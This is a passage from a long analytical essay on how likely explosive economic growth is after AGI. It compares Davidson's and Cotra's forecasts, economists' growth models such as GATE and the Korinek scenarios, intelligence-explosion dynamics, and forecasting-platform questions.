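The two forecasts for 2100 are therefore 60 percentage points apart mainly because one leaves out the evidence that the other is based on. Someone who knew only that people had tried to build AGI since 1956 might reasonably say 20 percent. Someone who also knew how quickly computation was getting cheaper, and had an estimate of how much AGI required, would have to adjust that figure by an amount that depended on how much they trusted the estimate. The 20 percent is more useful as a starting point than as an alternative to Cotra's forecast, and the weight of 15 percent suggests that Davidson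 saw it similarly.

Cotra's best guess was a probability of about 70 percent by 2080, with a low estimate of about 40 and a high one of about 90. Davidson lowered her best guess to 50 percent, mostly because he was more skeptical than she was that developers could train such a system on short tasks with quick feedback, which takes far less computation. He also doubted that a disembodied AI with human-level scientific skills would be enough for explosive growth.

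These choices greatly affect the result. If the chance of explosive growth given the AI stays at 60 percent, the overall odds would be 9 percent using only Davidson's historical analogies and 42 percent using only Cotra's best guess.

### Why the same theory predicts both stagnation and explosion

The 60 percent comes from Davidson's reading of economic history. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and most economists who project growth to 2100 extend that trend. Davidson calls this the "standard story". But world output has grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years, and he calls forecasts that extend this acceleration the "explosive growth story". Under a third view, the "ignorance story", nobody understands either pattern well enough to rule out another large increase in growth.

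He looked for a theory that would explain why growth should stay constant, and found few good ones. In most models, growth is constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. A slightly higher value makes growth accelerate without limit, and a slightly lower one makes it die away. Many standard projections avoid this problem by assuming that technology will keep improving at its recent rate, which rules out explosive growth from the start.

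Davidson puts a probability of about 75 percent on semi-endogenous growth theory as the explanation for the past century's economic growth. According to this theory, new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more researchers, and a growing population has supplied them. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. If the theory is right, growth in income per person will slow too, unless something else takes over the research. This is why he thinks a slowdown is the most likely outcome without advanced AI.

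The theory is one of a larger family of theories in which growth comes from ideas, and he gives that family a weight of about 80 percent. In this theory, growth accelerated for so long because of a feedback loop. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even though they could afford more. AI that can replace both workers and researchers would restore it, since people could spend the extra output on more AI, which would produce more ideas.

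In the other main family of theories, growth comes from accumulating equipment and skills. Some of these models also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers, so Davidson raised his figure from 80 to 90 percent. He then lowered it back to 80, because no one has observed an economy in which machines can replace every worker, and theories that fit the past might not hold in one.

Many economic historians prefer another account, in which growth jumped once around the industrial revolution and did not accelerate smoothly before it. The ancient data are too poor to settle the matter. Davidson argues that someone who accepts this account still needs a reason to think there will be no more jumps. That seems right as a reply to anyone who gives explosive growth no chance, but it doesn't justify 80 percent. That figure depends on the feedback loop being the main cause of the acceleration,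 and he says he had little time to compare it with other causes.

He had even less evidence about bottlenecks. He lists regulation, raw materials, slow experiments and the time people need to adjust, and says that he did "very little research" on whether any of them would hold growth below 30 percent. He doubts it mostly by analogy with China, which averaged 9.5 percent growth for four decades while catching up with richer countries, and with the many firms that grow by 30 percent a year. He also argues that the incentive to remove any obstacle would be enormous. The evidence for his 25 percent chance of such a bottleneck is so limited that a reader could raise it to 50 without contradicting anything else in the report. The overall odds would then fall from 28 to 19 percent.

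### What the 30 percent refers to

In his appendix, Davidson gives a 30 percent probability to explosive growth this century, which already allows for the chance that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives. Conditional on such AI being developed, he gives 60 percent, and the "more than one third" in his main text is a cautious lower limit for that conditional probability. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, describe the 30 percent figure as "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems".

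The confusion is understandable because 30 percent is also the growth rate that counts as explosive and Davidson's lower limit for the chance that AI arrives in time. But someone who took his 30 percent as conditional on AI arriving in time, and multiplied it by his 45 percent chance of that happening, would get less than 14 percent, about half his actual estimate.

The 10 percent is a lower limit, so it is also a mistake to treat it as his forecast. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss Cotra's timeline, and a lower limit was enough for that. But "at least 10 percent" is consistent with both 11 percent and 90 percent, so nobody can work out an average growth rate from it. The appendix is more useful because it covers the whole range of growth rates, but its only deadline is 2100.

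Spreading the 28 percent evenly over the century would not solve that problem. Davidson was sceptical of explosive growth before about 2040, partly because no large sector of the economy was growing at anything like 30 percent. The economist William Nordhaus had also run seven tests on American data for signs that growth was about to accelerate. Five showed no movement in that direction, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would begin around 2100. The data ended in 2014, before most of the recent progress in AI, so they are weak evidence about the years after 2040. Most of Davidson's 28 percent must therefore fall in the second half of the century, but he doesn't say how much, so a budget office that wanted odds for 2050 would have to supply its own timeline.

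### Growth inside the definition of AI

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so her 70 percent for 2080, taken literally, is already close to a forecast of explosive growth. Multiplying it by 60 percent would lower it to 42 percent, subtracting 28 points for doubts that the 70 percent already takes into account.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra spoke more loosely of systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration, which removes some of this double counting. On that reading, it is fair to lower the odds to account for regulation, but not for the chance that AI workers aren't capable of speeding up growth. Davidson's 80 percent would have to be dropped, along with any part of the 25 percent for bottlenecks that concerns what the technology can achieve.

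Cotra estimated when people could afford to train a system with certain abilities. She did not estimate growth, but assumed that such a system would transform the economy. Davidson reads her dates as dates for a virtual worker, which is defined by its abilities, so he can multiply her probabilities by the odds of explosive growth without counting the economic effect twice. Using "80 percent by 2100" from her report elsewhere requires the same reading, and the figure applies only if the AI in question is the one whose training costs she estimated.

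Davidson set out to test whether Cotra's probabilities were too high, but her framework has most of the weight in his own timeline, so using his overall odds as independent support for hers would also be circular. Without her framework, and with equal weight on the survey and the historical analogies, the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is 30 percent and the odds of explosive growth are about 18 percent. The claim of at least 10 percent therefore doesn't depend on Cotra's work, although the central estimate of 30 percent for explosive growth does.

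### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review drafts. Benjamin Jones, who had written a well-known paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, praised the report's balance. He thought 30 percent growth "very unlikely" but declined to give a number.

Jones objected first to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. Growth in the distant past was close to zero, so a small change in the estimate of it greatly changes the ratio. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, growth has since risen a hundredfold to 3 percent, and by the same logic 300 percent would be next. He argued that history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

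Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3 percent, since growth had never risen by more than a fraction of a point by then. Each has shown that the other's way of extrapolating from the past is unreliable, so the historical comparison is too weak to support either a high probability or a very low one.

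Jones's main objection concerned bottlenecks. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. One combine harvester in Illinois gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours in 2018, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The economy's growth then depends on the tasks that remain slow. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Even a brilliant AI scientist might have to wait years for a new particle accelerator.

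Davidson replied that output could grow a long way before such limits mattered. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30 percent, and would require no new products. Jones answered that poor countries fail to adopt existing technology mainly because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those. Davidson thought that a shortage of skills also explained much of the gap, and that AI could supply skills directly.

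They came closest to a measurable disagreement when they asked what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase. His figure follows from a standard formula for output Y when people need both kinds of task:

Y = (½ a^ρ + ½ b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the amount of automated work, b is the amount of other work, and ρ measures how well one can substitute for the other. Davidson used ρ = −½. If a and b both start at 1 and a grows without limit, the first term goes to zero and output rises from 1 to (½)^(−2), which is 4. The same formula gives Jones's answer when ρ is about −1.7, which makes automated work a much poorer substitute for other work.

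At 30 percent a year, a fourfold increase would take a little over five years and a 50 percent increase about a year and a half. So even Jones's figure allows one year of explosive growth if the change comes fast enough, but neither figure allows the ten years that Davidson's appendix requires. The increase also depends on the share of tasks AI takes over. If it took over 80 percent, output could rise 25-fold with Davidson's ρ, enough for twelve years of explosive growth, but only about 2.6-fold with the ρ that matches Jones's answer. A virtual worker would probably do more than half of all tasks, so the case they discussed may be too pessimistic for the AI Davidson had in mind.

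By the end of the exchange, Jones granted that 30 percent growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. He also stressed that displaced workers and the owners of outdated equipment would try to block the change. Davidson conceded that this could delay explosive growth considerably, but he thought only one region needed to allow it, because others would follow or be left far behind.

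Jones's objections mostly concern the 25 percent chance of a bottleneck. If someone persuaded by him raised that figure to 75 percent and changed nothing else, the overall odds would be about 10 percent, Davidson's lower limit. At 95 percent, the odds would fall to about 3 percent, too low to support the claim of "at least 10 percent."

Anton Korinek, another reviewer, raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems could grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly (Davidson mentions this in a note). Whether that would be explosive growth depends on whether statisticians count what AI systems produce for one another, so two people who expect the same events could still give different odds.

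### The estimate with a 2026 timeline

Davidson's own timeline has become much shorter. In 2021 he gave the virtual worker a 45 percent chance of arriving by 2080. In a later simulation that uses his beliefs as inputs, the median date for AGI is 2043, with an 80 percent chance by about 2070. Economic growth in the median run rises from 5 to 20 percent in 2.4 years, which fits his earlier suspicion that two decades was too long a lag. But the simulation assumes that enough computing power will produce AGI, so its dates leave out some of the doubts he included in 2021.

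*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look back at Cotra's report, credits her with foreseeing the present AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It says most of the current debate is over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That range fits the views of people who follow AI closely better than those of experts at large. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026 still had an overall median in the late 2050s.

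The panel's forecast can replace Davidson's 45 percent. A straight line between the panel's 60 percent for 2065 and its 80 percent for 2100 gives about 69 percent by 2080. Multiplying that by Davidson's one third gives 23 percent, and multiplying it by his 60 percent gives 41 percent. The panel's figure for 2080 is almost the same as Cotra's 2020 best guess, so most of the rise from Davidson's 28 percent to 41 percent comes from dropping the discount he applied to her estimate. These results are simple arithmetic, and no one has published them as a forecast.

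The panel's definition matches the virtual worker fairly well, except that the panel's AGI may cost five times as much as a human. Davidson's 60 percent assumes AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, so the 41 percent is too high unless costs fall soon after AGI arrives. The latest AI Impacts survey gives a median of 2098 for automating every occupation, and using that date would bring the result below 30 percent.

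With timelines this short, the date of AGI affects the answer less than it did in 2021. If AGI were certain to arrive by 2080, the panel-based estimate would rise from 41 percent to 60. Replacing Davidson's 60 percent with Clancy's lowest figure for growth after automation, 10 percent, would cut the estimate from 41 percent to 7.

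## How fast do economic models say the economy would grow after AGI?

Clancy's 10 percent and Davidson's 60 percent are both judgements about what happens once machines can do people's work. Economists have built growth models to study this, and the results differ widely, mostly because of a few assumptions whose effects anyone can check with a calculator.

### Machines that pay for more machines

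A standard simple equation for a country's output is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, and A is productivity, which rises when people find better ways to use capital and labour. Doubling the capital without adding workers multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of 32 percent. Each new machine therefore adds less output than the one before, and investment alone can't keep an economy growing for long.

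AGI would change this because people could buy labour as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, which then pays for twice as much investment. If machines do all the work, the equation becomes Y = A × K, and the economy grows each year by A times the share of output that people reinvest. For example, if a dollar's worth of machines produced 50 cents of output a year and people reinvested 30 percent of it, the economy would grow by 15 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. The growth rate would stay constant rather than fading or speeding up.

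Growth speeds up if some of the extra output pays for research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where K now includes AI workers. Productivity grows at a rate proportional to I^λ / A^φ, where I is spending on research. A high λ means that extra spending speeds up progress a lot, and a high φ means that new ideas quickly become harder to find. They show that growth keeps accelerating if

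λ/φ + β > 1

Their estimate of λ/φ for the American economy is 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. This means that doubling all machines and AI workers has to raise output by at least 60 percent. Building an exact copy of every factory should double output, which would easily meet the condition. Inputs that nobody can copy, such as land, lower β, but they would have to matter a great deal to bring it below 0.68.

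Acceleration can still take a long time to become explosive. Suppose growth starts at 10 percent a year and rises by a fifth each time output doubles. The first doubling takes about seven years and the sixth takes about three. Growth reaches 30 percent after about 30 years, when output is 64 times its starting level. An economy that started at 20 percent would reach 30 percent in only about seven years. The same theory can therefore support a ramp-up lag of decades or of a few years. Some models of this kind eventually predict infinite output, though nobody takes that prediction literally.

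### The price of a digital worker

Even without research, growth could be explosive if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which technology stands still and people invest a share s of output in ordinary capital and in computers that replace workers. If c is the cost of the hardware that does one person's work, their result implies roughly

growth = 30% × (s / 0.2) × ($15,000 / c)^0.7

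They get $15,000 by assuming that AI software could be as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, people would have to save and invest 20 percent of output for growth to reach 30 percent. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more. Robin Hanson made a similar calculation in 2001, in which growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent once machines do most jobs.

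The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does, so people who accept the same growth equations can still disagree about explosive growth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave AGI by 2043 less than a 1 percent chance, estimate that the brain performs at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At the same hardware prices, a digital worker would then cost over a billion dollars and the economy would hardly grow. If AGI needed only one ten-thousandth of that computation, a worker would cost $150,000 and growth would be about 6 percent.

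Erdil and Besiroglu cautiously assume that hardware prices stay constant, although prices fall in reality. They find that a delay of a few years between investing and having working machines lowers growth only slightly.

### One task that stays human

So far, we have assumed that machines can do everything. Suppose instead that an economy has ten equally important tasks. Machines do nine, and the amount of work they do doubles every year. People do the tenth, and the amount they do never changes.

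What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily people can use more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on the tasks that get cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, output in the ten-task economy is

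Y = 1 / (0.9/a + 0.1/b)

where a is the amount of machine work and b is the amount of human work, both starting at 1. The table also gives the results for an elasticity of 0.25.

| Year | Machine work | Output (elasticity 0.5) | Growth | Output (elasticity 0.25) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 82% | 1.68 | 68% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.08 | 69% | 2.06 | 23% |
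| 3 | 8 | 4.71 | 53% | 2.14 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.40 | 36% | 2.15 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 7.80 | 22% | 2.15 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 64 | 8.77 | 12% | 2.15 | under 0.1% |
| Limit | | 10.00 | | 2.15 | |

With the higher elasticity, output can never rise more than tenfold, however much the machines produce. By the sixth year, people spend 88 percent of their income on the one task that machines can't do. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and Benjamin Jones's point about farming is based on it.

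But the human task limits the level of output, so it stops growth only once output gets near that limit. The economy in the table still has four years of explosive growth at an elasticity of 0.5, and one year at 0.25. Both cases include at least one year of explosive growth but fall short of a decade of it, as in Jones's exchange with Davidson.

The limit is higher if displaced workers can move. In the example, nine tenths of the workforce used to do tasks that machines have taken over. If all of them could do the tenth task equally well, there would be ten times as much human work, and the limit would rise from 10 to 100 at an elasticity of 0.5 and from 2.15 to about 22 at 0.25. In general, if machines make a share f of tasks practically free and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

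(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The last few tasks therefore matter enormously. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks allows a hundredfold increase, and automating 99 percent allows a ten-thousandfold increase. An AI that can do "nearly all" human work could mean either.

Nobody has measured the elasticity very well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they report that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no limit, because people can replace the human task with more of the others.

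Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti argue for a lower elasticity of substitution between tasks in a 2026 paper on weak links, the slow tasks that hold back the rest. According to Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti use evidence on how easily firms replace labour with capital to set an upper bound on this elasticity, then assume a value below 0.5. When wages rise, a firm can change how much of each task it uses or give whole tasks to machines. Replacing labour with capital includes both responses, while substitution between tasks includes only the first, so it should be harder.

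The gap between the two halves of the table shows how much a lower elasticity could matter. But all of this evidence comes from economies where people still do most tasks, so it can't show which tasks people would keep doing after AGI.

### Arguments on both sides

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that a sudden wave of automation could produce explosive growth without any permanent acceleration. The formula for the limit implies that output can rise about sixfold if machines take over 60 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. Growth would average 30 percent a year if that rise took seven years, but less than 5 percent if it took forty.

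Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and a preference for goods and services produced by humans. Their most common complaint is that critics identify an obstacle without working out how much growth it would still allow. The preference for human work, for instance, is a version of the ten-task economy. If people insisted on human work for a tenth of what they buy, output could still rise tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5 before that preference stopped growth. The objection would be much stronger at an elasticity of 0.25.

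They take regulation more seriously. Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting how companies develop or use AI, but they would probably have to coordinate worldwide and keep the restrictions in place for a long time. That would get harder as better chips and algorithms made AI cheaper to train. Temporary or patchy restrictions would mostly delay the growth.

They put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by the end of the century at "about even". This estimate covers both events, so it already allows for the possibility that AGI never comes. If widespread automation has an 80 percent chance this century, even odds overall imply about a 62 percent chance that explosive growth follows it. That is close to the 65 percent Besiroglu gave in the Asterisk debate and to Davidson's 60 percent.

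They warn against putting much confidence in the number, because economists have only tested these growth models on economies that run on human labour. The even odds are their own judgement after weighing the arguments, and none of their equations contains a probability.

### From investment to automated tasks

The models described so far take the amount of automation as given. A second kind also predicts it, so a single run gives both a date for AGI and a path for economic growth. One example is Davidson's 2023 model of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. His simulation with a median AGI date of 2043 is based on this model.

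*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, uses a similar account of automation and adds a fuller model of the economy. It starts with investment in chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Expanding the supply very quickly raises the cost per chip, because factories take around two years to build and their specialised equipment is hard to make in large numbers. About 30 percent of existing computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

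That last figure would greatly reduce growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which assumes far less depreciation. If digital workers lost 30 percent of their capacity a year and other capital lost 5 percent, growth would fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent. The hardware for one digital worker would have to cost about $7,000 to bring growth back to 30 percent. But chips become obsolete largely because better ones replace them, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave out those improvements too, so it would be unfair to add only the depreciation.

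Some of the money in *GATE* goes to research on hardware, which improves only new chips, and on software, which also makes existing chips more useful. Past studies found that every 9 to 16 months, software progress halved the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. The model multiplies raw computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute", its single measure of the computing resources available to AI developers. Progress slows as hardware and software approach their physical limits. Total computation is also capped, because the planet can shed only so much of the heat that computers give off.

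The world then divides its effective compute between training AI systems and running them. More training lets AI do harder tasks, while more compute for running it provides more digital workers for the tasks it can already do. Up to a point, using more compute to run a system can make up for less training. In one of the paper's examples, giving a system up to 100 times more compute for a hard task has the same effect as ten times more training.

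To link computation to automation, Davidson's takeoff model introduced the FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). The gap measures how much more computation it takes to automate all tasks than to start automating a significant share of them. In *GATE*, each tenfold increase in effective compute within the gap automates the same additional share of tasks.

Suppose that machines already do 10 percent of tasks, that AI would begin to take over more once it was trained with 10³⁰ operations, and that it could do all of them at 10³⁵, a gap of 10⁵. Each tenfold increase in training across that gap would automate another 18 percent of all tasks. If the training budget, measured in effective compute, grew tenfold every year, AI would take five years to cross the gap and reach full automation. With a gap of 10⁹, starting at 10²⁶ operations, each tenfold increase would automate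 only another 10 percent of all tasks, and the process would take nine years.

A wider gap therefore spreads the economic effects over a longer period, much of which comes before AGI, so the simulation needs no separate term for fast growth without AGI.

Finally, the model adds the digital workers to the human workers in each automated task. It combines all the tasks using an elasticity of substitution below 1, so tasks still done only by humans limit the gains from automating the others. It then combines the result with ordinary capital and with land or other resources in fixed supply. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle starts again.

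### What is sampled and what is fixed

To get probabilities from such a model, someone has to decide how likely different inputs are, as Davidson did when he ran his takeoff model with his own beliefs. Each run has its own AGI date and growth path, which makes a separate guess about the ramp-up lag unnecessary.

*GATE* lets users sample the FLOP gap from a wide range, because nobody knows how quickly automation would spread once it began. Users can also change how much computation full automation takes, how easily one task can substitute for another, how much research speeds up progress and how costly it is to expand quickly. But the model keeps productivity outside AI constant and has a fixed set of tasks, so people never invent new kinds of work. The human workforce grows at a constant rate regardless of what happens in the simulation.

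Assuming constant productivity makes the model's growth too slow, because it leaves out better medicines, materials and ordinary machines. Other assumptions make growth too fast. In the default version, workers who lose a task to AI move to another at no cost. A "social planner" who knows how AI will develop also makes every investment decision for the whole world, aiming to maximise people's consumption over time.

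Users can switch on a setting that makes the planner uncertain. For example, the planner might give a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. This belief only makes the planner invest less. It isn't Epoch AI's estimate of that chance, and the simulation still doesn't produce odds of explosive growth.

### The results from GATE

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the model's default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent. They had expected explosive growth, but not so long before full automation, because the default elasticity of about 0.6 makes the remaining human tasks a real constraint.

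They then added assumptions that slowed growth in the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less in it, investors are uncertain how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks at all. Under these assumptions, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. It still became explosive around the point of full automation.

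The dates in these runs are much less believable. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The main reason is that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The largest real commitment they mention, OpenAI's Stargate project, is $500 billion. The investment makes sense for the planner because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would capture much of that value. With less generous assumptions about research and investor confidence, the planner still invests about 15 percent of world output.

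If the model's dates are wrong, its link between automation and growth is only partly right, because growth depends on how fast automation is rising as well as on how far it has gone. An economy that took twenty years to automate 30 percent of its tasks would grow much more slowly along the way than one that took three years. If the real world invests far less than the model's planner does, it will probably also grow more slowly at each level of automation.

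Potlogea and Ho report that their simulations produce large accelerations "more often than not". This describes the simulations they chose to run and isn't a probability, because nobody has weighted those simulations by how likely their assumptions are. They don't offer a probability, though they argue that anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent is probably overconfident. They also admit that they could keep adding obstacles until growth looked normal, but they would then be choosing the answer in advance.

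Critics think the model is wrong in both directions. Economists object that it ignores the slow spread of new technology, the need for robots to do manual work, and the power of large firms to restrict supply. Some AI researchers object that it can't represent AI systems rapidly improving their own software while the rest of the economy changes little. These errors may not cancel out.

### Fifteen percent growth by 2030

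In the Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues assume how capable AI will be in 2030, rather than predicting it, and work out what would follow for the American economy. In their extreme scenario, AI can do 50 percent of the economy's tasks, people use it for 60 percent of those, and it more than doubles productivity where they use it. AI therefore does 30 percent of all tasks, or nearly half of the cognitive work in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

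A short formula gives most of the effect on productivity. It multiplies labour's share of income by AI's reach, its use and its gain per task (in logarithms):

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.14

The full model gives 13 percent. GDP rises by much more, to 32 percent above its level without AI, because AI makes capital more valuable and firms build 56 percent more of it. Most of the increase comes after 2027, so GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030. In the two milder scenarios it grows by 5.4 and 2.4 percent, compared with 2 percent without AI.

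The 15.4 percent is slightly below the result for *GATE* with default settings at the same level of automation. So two quite different models give growth of roughly 15 to 20 percent or more while AI is taking over around 30 percent of tasks within a few years. They differ mainly on whether automation will happen that quickly. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios and say the data can't yet rule out any of them.

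The result also depends on how easily firms can get more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21 percent above its path without AI if capital is hard to expand, and 43 percent above it if investors will supply any amount at the usual return. Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital is fairly easy to expand, partly because companies can raise money for data centres from all over the world and build them in a year or two. Shortages of chips or electricity would push the result towards the lower figure.

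The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of American workers. If AI eventually made all cognitive work practically free and every displaced worker moved into a physical job, the earlier formula would allow a sevenfold rise in output at an elasticity of 0.5. That is enough for seven years of growth at 30 percent, so a lack of robots doesn't by itself rule out a period of explosive growth. In the extreme scenario, however, cognitive workers have trouble making that move, and nearly 18 percent of them are unemployed in 2030.

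Faster research adds almost nothing by 2030. The research budget is a share of GDP, so AI increases it by making the economy bigger. In the extreme scenario, the larger budget raises the growth of useful ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, which leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. The effect is small partly because new ideas in the model don't improve AI. The scenario sets the rate of AI progress in advance, including any contribution from AI systems that help to build their successors. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard the effect on research as a likely lower bound.

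### What happens when survey answers go into the model

The same team used the model to calculate growth rates from the public's expectations about AI. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much of the work AI could do would actually be done with AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone or alongside a person, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job.

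Each answer sets one number in the model. For example, expecting AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, rather than two, gives a much higher value for AI's reach. The median respondent expected six, but also expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each person who answered all five questions. The median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3 percent, and the middle half of the results fell between 3 and 10 percent.

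Only 3,259 people, about 30 percent of the sample, answered every question. The rest said "not sure" at least once, and people who are sure about the future of AI may well have unusual views about it. The respondents also didn't forecast growth themselves. They answered questions about AI and job searches, and the economists used a model to calculate growth from those answers, with the same assumptions about capital and new tasks for everyone.

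The spread of results shows how much the respondents' best guesses differ, not how likely each growth rate is. A quarter of these respondents gave answers that imply growth above 10 percent, but that doesn't mean there is a 25 percent chance of such growth, or that any of them thinks so. Someone whose best guesses imply 5 percent might still think 15 percent quite possible. Getting odds from a survey like this would require asking each person for a range of answers and how likely each one is.

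### When research feeds on itself

Korinek also co-wrote a 2026 paper with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden that finds much faster growth. In the scenarios paper, Korinek and colleagues describe that result as an explosive, research-driven acceleration that their own scenarios can't generate because they leave out important feedback between research and automation. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the scenarios estimate what AI might do to the economy in less than four years if its progress follows a given path, while in the other paper research can change the path.

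*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out a simple version of the mathematics. If AI can do AI research as well as people can, research labour equals computing power multiplied by A, which now measures how efficiently the software uses that computing power. Each software improvement therefore adds research labour without requiring more chips. If computing power stays the same, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − φ), where λ and φ have the same meanings as before.

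Progress in software therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than φ, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu put the ratio of λ to φ at 0.32 for the whole American economy. Software would need a ratio above 1, more than three times as high, to accelerate on its own. That may be possible, because ideas in a young field could be much easier to find than in an average industry. With a lower ratio, AI research would still get a boost but would need more and more chips to keep accelerating.

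Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time. If training and testing a new system takes at least three months, there can be at most four rounds a year, however large the gain from each. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would be slower than the standard equations imply. He expects the fastest phase to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any further. He also notes that these equations describe AI that gets cheaper to run. AI that also gets more intelligent could progress faster.

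Growth in software efficiency affects GDP growth indirectly, by making digital workers cheaper. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a tenfold fall in their price makes growth five times as fast. From a starting rate of 30 percent a year, that would mean 150 percent, but the price of AI would stop being the main constraint long before growth reached that rate. Factories, power stations and the tasks that still needed humans would limit growth instead. A software explosion would therefore do more to bring AGI forward and shorten the ramp-up lag than to remove the limits on growth afterwards.

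| Model | Assumption about AI | Growth it produces | Does it give a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, digital workers | AI can replace workers for $15,000 of hardware each, and people invest 20% of output | 30% a year | No, but the authors separately judge the odds of automation and explosive growth this century to be about even |
| Davidson, takeoff model | Enough computing power leads to AGI | From 5% to 20% a year within 2.4 years in the median run | Yes, for dates as well as growth paths, based on his own beliefs about the inputs |
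| *GATE*, default settings | AI can do 30% of tasks, later 50–70% | Over 20% a year, later over 30% | No |
| *GATE*, with three added obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks, later all of them | 12% a year, later explosive | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does 30% of tasks by 2030, all of them cognitive | 15.4% a year in the United States | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, survey answers | Each respondent's own expectations for 2030 | Median of 5.3% a year in the United States | No, it shows only how opinions differ |

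## What do forecasting platforms imply?

Growth models mostly show what would happen if AI could do a given share of human work, not how likely that is. Forecasting platforms collect estimates of that likelihood from anyone willing to give them. On Metaculus, volunteers enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines their answers and scores each person once the outcome is clear. On Manifold, traders use play money to buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share can be read as a probability. Several questions on the two sites cover nearly the same event, so readers can check whether the answers are consistent.

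### The questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) is the starting question for the date of AGI. It requires a single system to pass every test on a list. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces the rules, describes the first test as a two-hour conversation in text, images and sound with judges who try to expose the machine. Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 contest essay, summarises the others. The system must assemble something as complicated as a model car, answer questions that require wide knowledge, turn a description of a simple program into working code, and explain its reasoning. None of the tests measures the system's running costs or its effect on the economy.

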